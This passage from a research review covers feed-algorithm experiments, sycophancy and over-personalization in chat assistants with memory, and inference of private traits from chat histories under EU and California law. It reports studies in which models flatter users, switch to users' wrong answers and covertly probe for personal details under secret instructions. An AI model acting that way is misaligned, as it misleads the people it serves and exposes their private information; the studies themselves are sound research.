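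A second experiment with the bots tested something closer to lock-in. After watching 30 videos from a far-right history, the bots switched to copying a centrist. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but a few far-right videos kept appearing there until the experiment ended, 90 videos after the switch. When bots watched 120 videos from a far-right history before switching, the sidebar adapted just as fast, but the homepage took longer.

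Clearing an account's watch history seems to have reset its recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused their accounts after clearing the histories and saw no sign of the earlier topics in the new recommendations.

### Whether recommendations changed opinions

Liu and colleagues tested whether the videos people watch change their opinions. They built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans in total. In three of them, participants saw a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a set of four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just seen, while for the rest, two did. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

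The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. The share of liberal videos people chose rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 points among conservatives. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The slant produced a significant shift in only two groups, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either grew more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect on their views.

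The two sets of suggestions differed by only one video in four. Liu and colleagues chose the moderates' first video at random. With slanted suggestions, moderates who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one, and they ended up with slightly more conservative views. Neither difference was detectable with balanced suggestions. So an arbitrary first video had a detectable effect on the rest of the session only when the site treated it as a sign of what the person wanted. Part of the difference in choices arose because the slanted site offered fewer liberal videos after a conservative start.

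Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and his co-authors worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, while others kept the usual algorithm. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) gives the sample as 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, from October to December. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms, but they did not report significant changes in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

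Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the chronological feed reduced posts from like-minded sources from 53.7 to 48.1 per cent of what people saw on Facebook, but also reduced posts from the other side, from 20.7 to 18.7 per cent. Uncivil content dropped by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. These changes could have pushed opinions in different directions. A companion experiment tested the filter bubble more directly by cutting like-minded content on Facebook by about a third, and also produced no measurable change on eight attitude measures.

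The Integrity Institute, in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, argues that these experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization in the United States, although it has other reasons to doubt that theory. It estimates that changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half had an effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise in polarization of 1.1 standard deviations. If an effect of 0.03 accumulated every six weeks without fading, it would reach 1.1 in less than five years. Nobody has shown that the effect would accumulate, but a study of a few months cannot rule it out.

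### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Removing an algorithm may also change nothing because its effects are already permanent. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, some had switched to the algorithmic feed, some had switched to the chronological one, and others had stayed on whichever feed they already used.

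These are the effects of switching, in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had:

| | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

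Affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) did not change in either direction, but views on specific issues did. For example, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

The comparison for switching off included 3,759 people, three times as many as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain why switching off had no effect. That comparison's estimate for political views has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which rules out a reversal of 0.12.

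Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. X's algorithm showed users more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did (27 against 22 per cent) and far fewer from news outlets (11 against 27 per cent). By the end, 11.7 per cent of people who switched it on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off does not remove them. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts.

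This is the best evidence of lock-in from a real platform, but it is partly inferred. No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had used it for an unknown length of time, and they differed from those who had deliberately avoided it. Weighting the groups to match in age, education and other characteristics did not change the result. Still, someone who likes to be in control might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it.

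X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent) as well as for Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent). It favoured each user's own side only in posts by activists. This is not quite a filter bubble, which would show each side more of its own opinions. A platform can skew all its users' feeds in one direction without profiling anyone. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* similarly reports a Republican skew in the feeds of automated accounts, and tests whether the popularity of the videos could explain it.

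### Why the results differ

Longer exposure does not reliably produce larger effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. They tried five methods, such as promoting posts that both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

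| Experiment | Time | Affective polarization | Views on issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted suggestions on a copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | No consistent change | Small shifts in two groups |
| Hostile posts moved up or down on X | 10 days | About 2 points out of 100 | – |
| X's algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | No change | 0.12 standard deviations |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No change | No change |
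| Five new rankings on three platforms | Up to 6 months | 1.5 points out of 100 | – |

The two experiments that changed feelings about the other party were designed to do so by altering particular kinds of content. Switching to a chronological feed is less targeted. Moving hostile posts for ten days had about as much effect as months of the gentler rankings, so what people see may matter more than how long they see it, but the methods differed too much to be sure.

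Stray and colleagues' result partly addresses the objection that most experiments are too short. The effect was small, at 0.03 standard deviations, though they point out that the gap between Americans' feelings about the two parties has grown by only about 0.6 points a year. Their software worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones. With the new rankings, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, which fits the earlier finding that Twitter users did not want the political tweets its algorithm chose. Four of the five rankings applied the same standard to everyone, so the experiment provides evidence about the effects of content but little about the effects of personalization.

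Users' own choices weaken the effect of any algorithm. Even when suggestions were balanced, participants in Liu and colleagues' study picked videos from their own side more often than chance would predict. A chronological Facebook feed still consists largely of posts from friends, pages and groups that users chose earlier, some perhaps at the algorithm's suggestion.

Political news makes up a small fraction of what people see on Facebook, while many people go to X for it. Attachment to a party, which may go back decades, is also harder to change than an opinion of a recent news story, which can shift in a few weeks. An experiment on X that measured only partisanship would have found no effect.

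### What carries over to choosing a mode of help

As in the X experiment, an inference made by an assistant with memory can outlast the system that made it if it leads the user to do something lasting. Suppose an assistant guesses that a student prefers quick answers and asks, "Should I always answer like this?" If the student says yes, the guess becomes an explicit instruction, which the assistant should normally keep. The student would then still get quick answers even if a designer later turned off all inference. To prevent this, the profile should record whether the student volunteered an instruction or accepted a suggestion, and the assistant should check accepted suggestions again after a while.

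Such traces don't always last. Spotify users could also follow a podcast, yet the effects faded within weeks. One possible reason is that posts from a followed account appear automatically, whereas listeners have to press play on a podcast. A saved instruction to an assistant is more like a followed account, because it applies to every later conversation without any action by the user.

The same asymmetry applies when a designer tests memory by having users turn it off for a month. Even if nothing changes, memory may already have shaped how they ask questions or what they expect from an answer. Liu and colleagues' results for moderates suggest offering a balanced choice of modes throughout the first few sessions, so that an accidental first choice doesn't determine the rest.

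Other findings transfer poorly. Variety is a reasonable goal for news, but a student who learns best from guiding questions loses nothing by getting them every time. With three modes to choose from, getting the same one repeatedly is a problem only if it is the wrong one. The political results also provide little evidence about whether a mode of help makes people more capable or more dependent, so a designer would have to measure that directly.

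Assistants also recover from wrong guesses differently than recommender systems do. YouTube's sidebar adapted within about 30 videos because the bots could watch something else and YouTube could track what they watched. An assistant that gives one answer at a time gets no such signal unless the user objects or the assistant offers an alternative, and 30 conversations may take a month. Exploration also takes more of the user's time with an assistant. A TikTok user can swipe away an unsuitable video in seconds, while a student who gets guiding questions at midnight may lose half an hour.

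## How chat assistants flatter and narrow when they adapt

Unlike a recommender system, a chat assistant writes each answer from scratch, so a user profile can change what the answer says as well as its subject. For example, the profile can change whether the assistant tells users they were in the wrong.

An assistant with memory reads its stored notes along with the user's question. Suppose a student's profile records that they value honesty over tact, and the student asks whether it was wrong to call a friend's cooking bland. The note has no bearing on how the friend felt, but it suggests which answer the student would like to hear, and the prompt includes no instruction to ignore that preference.

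*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that models give such notes a lot of weight. After adjustment for length, the notes received more than twice as much attention as the question, where attention measures how strongly a model draws on each piece of earlier text as it writes. Memory systems also retrieved notes for questions unrelated to the user's interests.

Models may learn to follow these hints from human ratings, if people prefer answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this preference in three collections of ratings. In two, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 9 to 11 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one, and in the third, 1.5 points more often. The gaps were often largest where the user deserved agreement, so ratings alone are a weak explanation for flattery.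 AI graders may add to it. When the researchers had a model write marking instructions for "supportiveness", these rewarded answers that "validate their views".

### Advice before and after two weeks of conversation

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested how context from real users affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges took their everyday questions to a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 messages each. The researchers then gave these conversations to several models and looked for two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy is flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Perspective sycophancy is reflecting their point of view too closely, for example by explaining immigration policy to a conservative in conservative terms.

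To measure agreement, they took ten disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the forum had decided that the poster did. They rewrote each one as a question any of the students might ask, ending with something like "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

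| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a profile drawn from the conversations had a much larger effect than the conversations did. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the facts about the user. Giving the models the profile without the instruction would have separated the effects of the two.

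The sizes of these changes are also uncertain. In Jain and colleagues' regression, the estimates apply to participants who were neither men nor liberals, of whom there were only eight. They found no significant differences by gender or politics, but a study of 38 people could easily miss some.

Llama 4 Scout showed the opposite pattern, possibly because it was bad at building profiles. It also produced gibberish when given 38 per cent of the students' conversations, and the researchers excluded those cases. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either kind of context, so context doesn't make every model more agreeable.

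The results differed for perspective sycophancy, which an accurate profile of the user can make worse. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explained policies on ten political topics, with and without access to a student's conversations, and the student rated on a four-point scale how close each explanation was to their own views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on average. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it could infer nothing.

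### Separating the profile from the conversation

A user may be right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted more agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They generated 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person, and sent them to 14 models. They varied what came before each message to separate the effect of a matching profile from that of social conversation in general.

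| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The person's profile | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| Long conversations with the same or another person, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

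The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the problem is the fit between the profile and the message. Social conversation had a smaller effect of its own, even when it came from a different person.

The results for unrelated text are less clear. The technical conversations about mathematics, science and code slightly reduced agreement. In Jain and colleagues' study, filler conversations with no details about the user increased agreement by 5 to 15 points in three models. Those conversations covered general facts and writing tasks, so their chattier tone may explain the difference.

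The profile did most harm when nothing separated it from the message. New users are in roughly this situation, with a few stored facts and no long conversation. The 7-point increase is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers designed every message to fit a profile, and most real questions have little to do with the user's beliefs.

### Notes that leave out the correction

A stored note can mislead a model more than the conversation it came from. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a mistaken belief to an assistant. The researchers later had models answer a related question and counted how often a model that was right without any context switched to the user's wrong answer.

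GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7 per cent of moral questions when given the whole earlier conversation. The rate was 41.2 per cent when it was given only the notes made by Mem0, a popular memory system, and 18.1 per cent with Zep, another memory system. On science and medicine, where the model had firmer knowledge, the rate rose from 1.1 per cent to at most 3.7 per cent.

Bensal and colleagues trace the problem to how the systems write their notes. Mem0 stored mainly what the user had said and dropped the assistant's objections, so its rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the mistaken moral belief (43.7 per cent) or challenged it (42.1 per cent). The rate fell to 6.9 per cent if the user had accepted the correction.

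Notes can also help, since the models followed them whether the user's moral belief was right or wrong. When the belief was right, Mem0's notes led models that had been wrong to change to the right answer 87 per cent of the time.

### Personal details where they don't belong

OP-Bench measures three kinds of over-personalization, one of which is flattery. Another is irrelevance, where the assistant brings up personal details that the question doesn't call for. Some of the test questions for this are far from the user's interests, and others are designed to seem related to them when they aren't. The third is repetition, where the assistant gives much the same answer to different questions about one interest.

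The benchmark has 1,700 questions based on long dialogues involving 20 people. Hu and colleagues tested six models without memory and with four memory systems. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, where 100 is best:

| | No memory | Simple retrieval | Mem0 | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 99.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Bait questions | 99.6 | 59.0 | 46.2 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |
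| Resisting false facts | 81.0 | 38.6 | 44.4 | 37.8 |
| Resisting one-sided moral claims | 83.4 | 43.4 | 51.0 | 47.6 |
| Resisting false memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.2 | 22.3 |
| Overall | 83.1 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 40.5 |

Adding memory cut the overall score by 26 to 61 per cent across all the models and memory systems. Part of that drop comes from the comparison itself, because a model without memory has no personal details to misuse and so automatically scores almost 100 on irrelevance. The results for false facts and moral claims are more informative, because a model without memory could also have agreed with those.

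Systems that turned the user's past into summaries and personality sketches generally did worse than simple retrieval, which looks up old passages. One of them, MemOS, was far better at recall (78 against 49 on a separate test with GPT-4o-mini) but scored only 42 on OP-Bench. A team that tests its assistant only on recall could therefore choose a system that overuses what it remembers.

### Fewer different answers

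*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory also narrows the range of answers. The researchers extracted preferences from 1,000 real chatbot conversations. For each preference, they generated a question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who wanted Python for one kind of cloud program might later ask which programming language suits another job. Python is a natural answer, but there are other good ones.

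Each model answered every question ten times, and a language model grouped together answers that would be equally useful. GPT-6 Sol's ten answers fell into an average of 3.7 groups without memory and between 2.2 and 2.8 with the five memory systems. Across six models, all ten answers fell into a single group in about 34 per cent of cases with memory, compared with 6 per cent without it.

Giving the models the full history made little difference on average, though it narrowed Claude Haiku 4.5's answers and broadened GLM-5.3-flash's. As in Bensal and colleagues' experiments, the problem came mainly from how memory systems select and condense the history.

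New users are most at risk of getting a narrower range of answers. When the history contained only the conversation that revealed the preference, a system called A-Mem reduced the number of different answers by 1.39. With up to 100 unrelated conversations added, the reduction was 0.54. The other three systems tested this way showed the same general pattern, though less smoothly. Users can't easily fix the problem themselves. Instructing the system to give diverse answers had little effect, and rewording the question only partly restored the range.

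A user normally sees one answer, not ten, and suggesting Python to someone who likes it may be good advice. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this objection by checking which options would be useful to each of 50 invented people and how many of those the models left out. Profiles and retrieved memories worsened narrowing by an average of 41.7 per cent across 13 models.

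Personalization can narrow the answers each person gets while increasing variety across people, as with Spotify's podcasts. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) found in one comparison that personalized AI agents made more distinctive choices for people than those people made for themselves. Distinctiveness and diversity fell more when the agents recommended items one at a time or relied on information about the same kind of item.

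The evidence on political views is thinner. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Nikhil Sharma and co-authors in which people who searched through a chatbot looked at more one-sided information, especially when the model reinforced their opinions. This resembles the filter bubble that critics feared feeds would create. But Jain and colleagues did not test whether explanations that reflected students' politics later changed their opinions, and Tan and colleagues used fixed histories, so neither study can show whether narrowing builds up over time.

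### Matching the user's manner

An assistant could adapt its tone but not its opinions. In *The Adaptation Paradox*, Brandt and Wang (2025) had 162 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. For half, the chatbot kept a friendly, moderately formal style. For the rest, it adjusted its style on every turn, following instructions from software that analysed small words, such as pronouns and articles, in the user's last five messages.

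People found the fixed style more satisfying, more personal and more humanlike. They even rated it as more adaptive (4.14 out of 5, against 3.74). They also trusted it more, but the difference was not significant. Brandt and Wang suggest that a style that keeps shifting makes a chatbot seem incoherent.

That may be right, but the experiment is weaker evidence about successful matching than it seems, because the adaptive chatbot matched its users' style no more closely on average than the fixed one did. It only stopped the match from declining as the conversation went on. Users therefore had to put up with a changing style that was little closer to their own than the fixed chatbot's. A chatbot that settled on a suitable style after a few messages and kept it might do better.

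Choosing one good tone for everybody can help. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), 312 people asked a chatbot for directions to an embassy on a map. The chatbot's tone, friendly or direct, was assigned at random rather than matched to the user. With the friendly version, 76 per cent found the embassy, compared with 62 per cent with the direct one, and people were more satisfied with the conversation (102 against 96 on a scale from 19 to 133). The friendly version also repeated instructions when people seemed confused, which may have helped more than its warmth. A third group, who only read step-by-step instructions, did best.

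Some evidence supports matching an assistant's personality to the user's. Ju (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, randomly paired 1,258 people with AI agents with different personalities and concluded that the right pairing helps. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that people tended to trust an assistant more, and delegate to it more willingly, when its style suited their personality. But people with similar personalities did not always prefer the same assistant, so designers can't derive a rule for assigning styles from this result.

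*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that people rated models that shared their opinions as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive. Matching the user's personality made less difference. A system that learns from satisfaction ratings may therefore learn to agree with users, which OpenAI believes is partly what happened with GPT-4o.

### Using a profile without mirroring it

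Jain and colleagues argue that an assistant can consider how users see themselves and still offer criticism. It could tell the student who values honesty that they can stay honest and still apologize, because the friend had not asked for a review. The assistant would then use the profile to shape its advice, but not to decide who was right.

Bensal and colleagues tested three ways to make Mem0 less sycophantic. One added a warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions. Another made Mem0 process the assistant's messages as well as the user's. The third replaced its notes with summaries, about as long, of what the user and the assistant had said.

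| Version of Mem0 | Switched to the user's wrong answer, moral questions | Same, science and medicine | Recall of past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| With a warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds without hurting recall, which is good evidence that memory doesn't have to cause so much sycophancy. On moral questions, though, they still led to about twice as many wrong switches as the full conversation did. They also had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as a user's history grew. To make Mem0 process the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled them as the user's, and the notes often recorded the mistake and its correction as one confused belief.

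Hu and colleagues had less success with methods that filter or condense memories after retrieval. The stronger ones improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20 per cent but often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5 per cent. Those that preserved recall improved the scores by no more than 6.7 per cent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction or justified disagreement, though they did not test this. An application could, for example, have the model check whether the student was wrong before it is given the profile, then use the profile to word the reply. Choosing a recipe this way would be dangerous, because a gluten allergy has to change the ingredients. So a designer would have to decide, for each kind of note, whether it may affect the substance of an answer or only its wording.

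## Privacy and the law on inferred traits

A user's profile usually includes a gluten allergy because the user mentioned it. But if someone asks every day for a month for a filling breakfast to eat before dawn, an assistant that knows when Ramadan falls can guess that they are Muslim, even if they never mentioned religion. People can keep a fact private only if they know which messages would reveal it. Which messages reveal it depends on how other people write, and a company with millions of conversations knows far more about that than any user does.

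The guess may also be wrong, since the early riser could be a baker. A user who never mentioned the subject has no reason to think there is anything to correct.

### What ordinary messages give away

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers often make this manoeuvre. The researchers gave nine language models public comments from 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including age, income and place of birth. GPT-4 was the most accurate, and its first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, ranging from 62.5 per cent for income to 97.8 per cent for sex. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers.

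The researchers didn't ask the Reddit users to confirm their traits, so a guess counted as right if it matched the researchers' own reading of the comments. They also picked forums where people were likely to reveal such traits, and left out the cases they were unsure about. The result shows that a model could infer what a person snooping through the comments would, but not how often a typical user reveals enough for this to work.

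Staab and colleagues then ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes names, places, ages and similar details. The tool protected attributes that people had stated plainly fairly well, cutting GPT-4's accuracy from 85 to 44 per cent. It gave little protection to the attributes that were hardest to infer, for which accuracy fell only from 69 to 62 per cent.

They also simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out its user's age, sex and place of residence. The chatbot guessed 59 per cent of these facts, even though the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. Peters and colleagues' hidden personality assessor suggests that real people might not notice such questions either.

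For real chatbot histories, the most detailed recent evidence comes from Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also stated their age, gender and country. About a third of all the messages in the donated histories contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which people described themselves directly, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess the three attributes from the rest. These accuracies follow from the results they report for each group:

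| | Always guessing the most common answer | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 43% | 81% |
| Gender | 66% | 76% |
| Age bracket | 40% | 52% |

Country was the easiest trait to infer, partly because Brazilians write in Portuguese. The gain for gender was modest. The model identified 89 per cent of the men but only half of the women, largely because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. When Nigerians and Pakistanis wrote fluent English or showed technical skill, it often placed them in the United States or Britain. Zaman and Garimella conclude that profiling exposes people who fit the stereotype and misrepresents those who don't.

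When the model settled on the right country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5 per cent of the history, or about 50 messages for the average donor, who had sent roughly 1,000. This helps to explain why Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found much weaker results for a newer model, which was given only one conversation per person.

Conversations about personal problems probably reveal more. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model inferred an average of nine out of 21 possible attributes from each of 240 conversations. The model's first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time, or about seven correct and two wrong per conversation. The conversations were synthetic, so real ones may reveal less.

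An assistant that acts for its user can also reveal the user's traits to other people. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this by giving a second model only the message an assistant wrote for a user and asking it to guess private facts about that user. For example, a colleague who receives an email moving a meeting "because of the treatment schedule" learns more than the user may have wanted to share.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

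These studies show what a model could infer, while *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had actually stored. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European law, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their data and donated it. They searched the files for the records ChatGPT creates when it updates its memory and found 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 people.

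Only 84 of these, or 4 per cent, followed a request from the user. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed some that users worded differently, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in languages other than English. Even if they missed as many requests as they found, ChatGPT would still have created more than nine in ten without a request.

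The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which covers almost any note about an account holder, including their taste in music. GPT-4o, which sorted the memories, classified 28 per cent as containing personal data. This figure is too low under the legal definition and is better read as the share with obviously personal details, such as a name or an occupation. GPT-4o's labels matched those of human annotators 74 per cent of the time.

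Seven per cent of the memories contained the kinds of data that the GDPR protects most strictly, usually about health, and 35 per cent of participants had a health-related memory. OpenAI's stated policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save such details unless the user asked.

The study also found psychological information in 52 per cent of the memories. Almost three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be as ordinary as a goal or a preference, so they don't necessarily amount to a profile of how people think. Emotions appeared in 14 per cent of these entries and beliefs in 11 per cent. Some were still intimate, such as one recording that the user had been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family.

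Dash and colleagues say in their abstract that 84 per cent of memories are directly grounded in what the user said. But that figure is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories, including ordinary words such as "the". GPT-4o's classification of the memories by meaning, which the researchers checked by hand on a small sample, is a better guide. It rated 77 per cent of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14 per cent as logical inferences, and 9 per cent as weakly supported or unsupported. For example, a request for "bands like Nirvana" led to the memory "User likes Nirvana". Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. If none did, the average person had about three doubtful entries out of 32.

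The percentages may not hold for ChatGPT today. The study counted notes that ChatGPT saved one at a time during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a newer system, launched in June 2026, that builds its memory in the background from many past chats and revises it as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". A weaker version had run alongside the saved notes since April 2025, so the 2,050 notes were probably never the whole profile.

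The newer system should leave fewer stale entries, but it makes a profile harder to trace back to specific messages. Dash and colleagues could match each note to the message that triggered it, whereas a statement that draws on 40 conversations has no single source. OpenAI now warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it.

### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues propose Attribution Shield, a tool that warns users before they send a message. They trained open models to predict the memory ChatGPT would create from the message and to suggest a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

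They tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94 per cent of the new versions revealed less about the user, and human annotators thought that 87 to 91 per cent still got a useful answer. The tool lets people see what their words imply before anyone else reads them, which they normally cannot do.

Rewording a question can't hide everything. ChatGPT still receives a question about quitting cannabis from the same account, and a system that looks across many chats could infer that the account holder uses cannabis. Rewording also works badly when the answer depends on personal details. For example, a patient who wants to know what their blood test means has to give the result.

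### What European law covers

The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for instance to predict their preferences, interests or behaviour. An assistant that infers that a user prefers guiding questions is therefore profiling that user. Profiling is legal, but the company needs a lawful basis such as consent, must tell people what it does with their data, and may not reuse the data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for.

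Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, which include data revealing health, religion, political opinions or ethnic origin. Companies may process these only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. Inferred information can also fall into these categories. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the name of someone's partner could do so because it indirectly revealed their sexual orientation. A label such as "analytic" falls outside these categories, but "loses track of long explanations" could count as health data if the system treats it as a sign of dyslexia or dementia.

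The GDPR also gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. Placing a student in a lower stream might qualify as such a decision, though choosing a short answer over a long one hardly would. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A company that only supplies the profile may therefore be responsible too.

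The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus package would change these rules, but none of the GDPR changes is law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The member states would let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of "legitimate interest". Many companies already rely on that basis, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows this. The member states would keep the current definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

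Two of the Commission's proposals would affect people who want to challenge a profile. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, one would replace the right concerning automated decisions with a list of cases where companies may make them. The other would let companies refuse or charge for some access requests, including those not exclusively about data protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this would weaken a central tool for uncovering profiling and discrimination. The change could also block studies like the one by Dash and colleagues, in which participants requested their data to give to researchers.

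An early draft went further and would have limited the special categories to data that "directly reveals" a trait, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*. The draft would still have protected a statement such as "I am Muslim", but not a record of someone eating breakfast before dawn for a month, which only suggests that the person is Muslim.

The EU's AI Act adds a ban, which has applied since February 2025, on AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a lender's assistant identifies impulsive users and falsely tells them that a loan offer ends in ten minutes. The ban could apply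 if they take on debts they can't repay, but it would not apply if the assistant merely showed them shorter answers.

### California's rule and a proposed right

California's Consumer Privacy Act is more explicit than the GDPR about inferences. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business uses to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, "psychological trends", intelligence, abilities or aptitudes. This covers nearly everything a designer of adaptive help might want to infer. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that people who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see its inferences, even those it generated internally or based on public information. The business does not have to reveal the algorithm.

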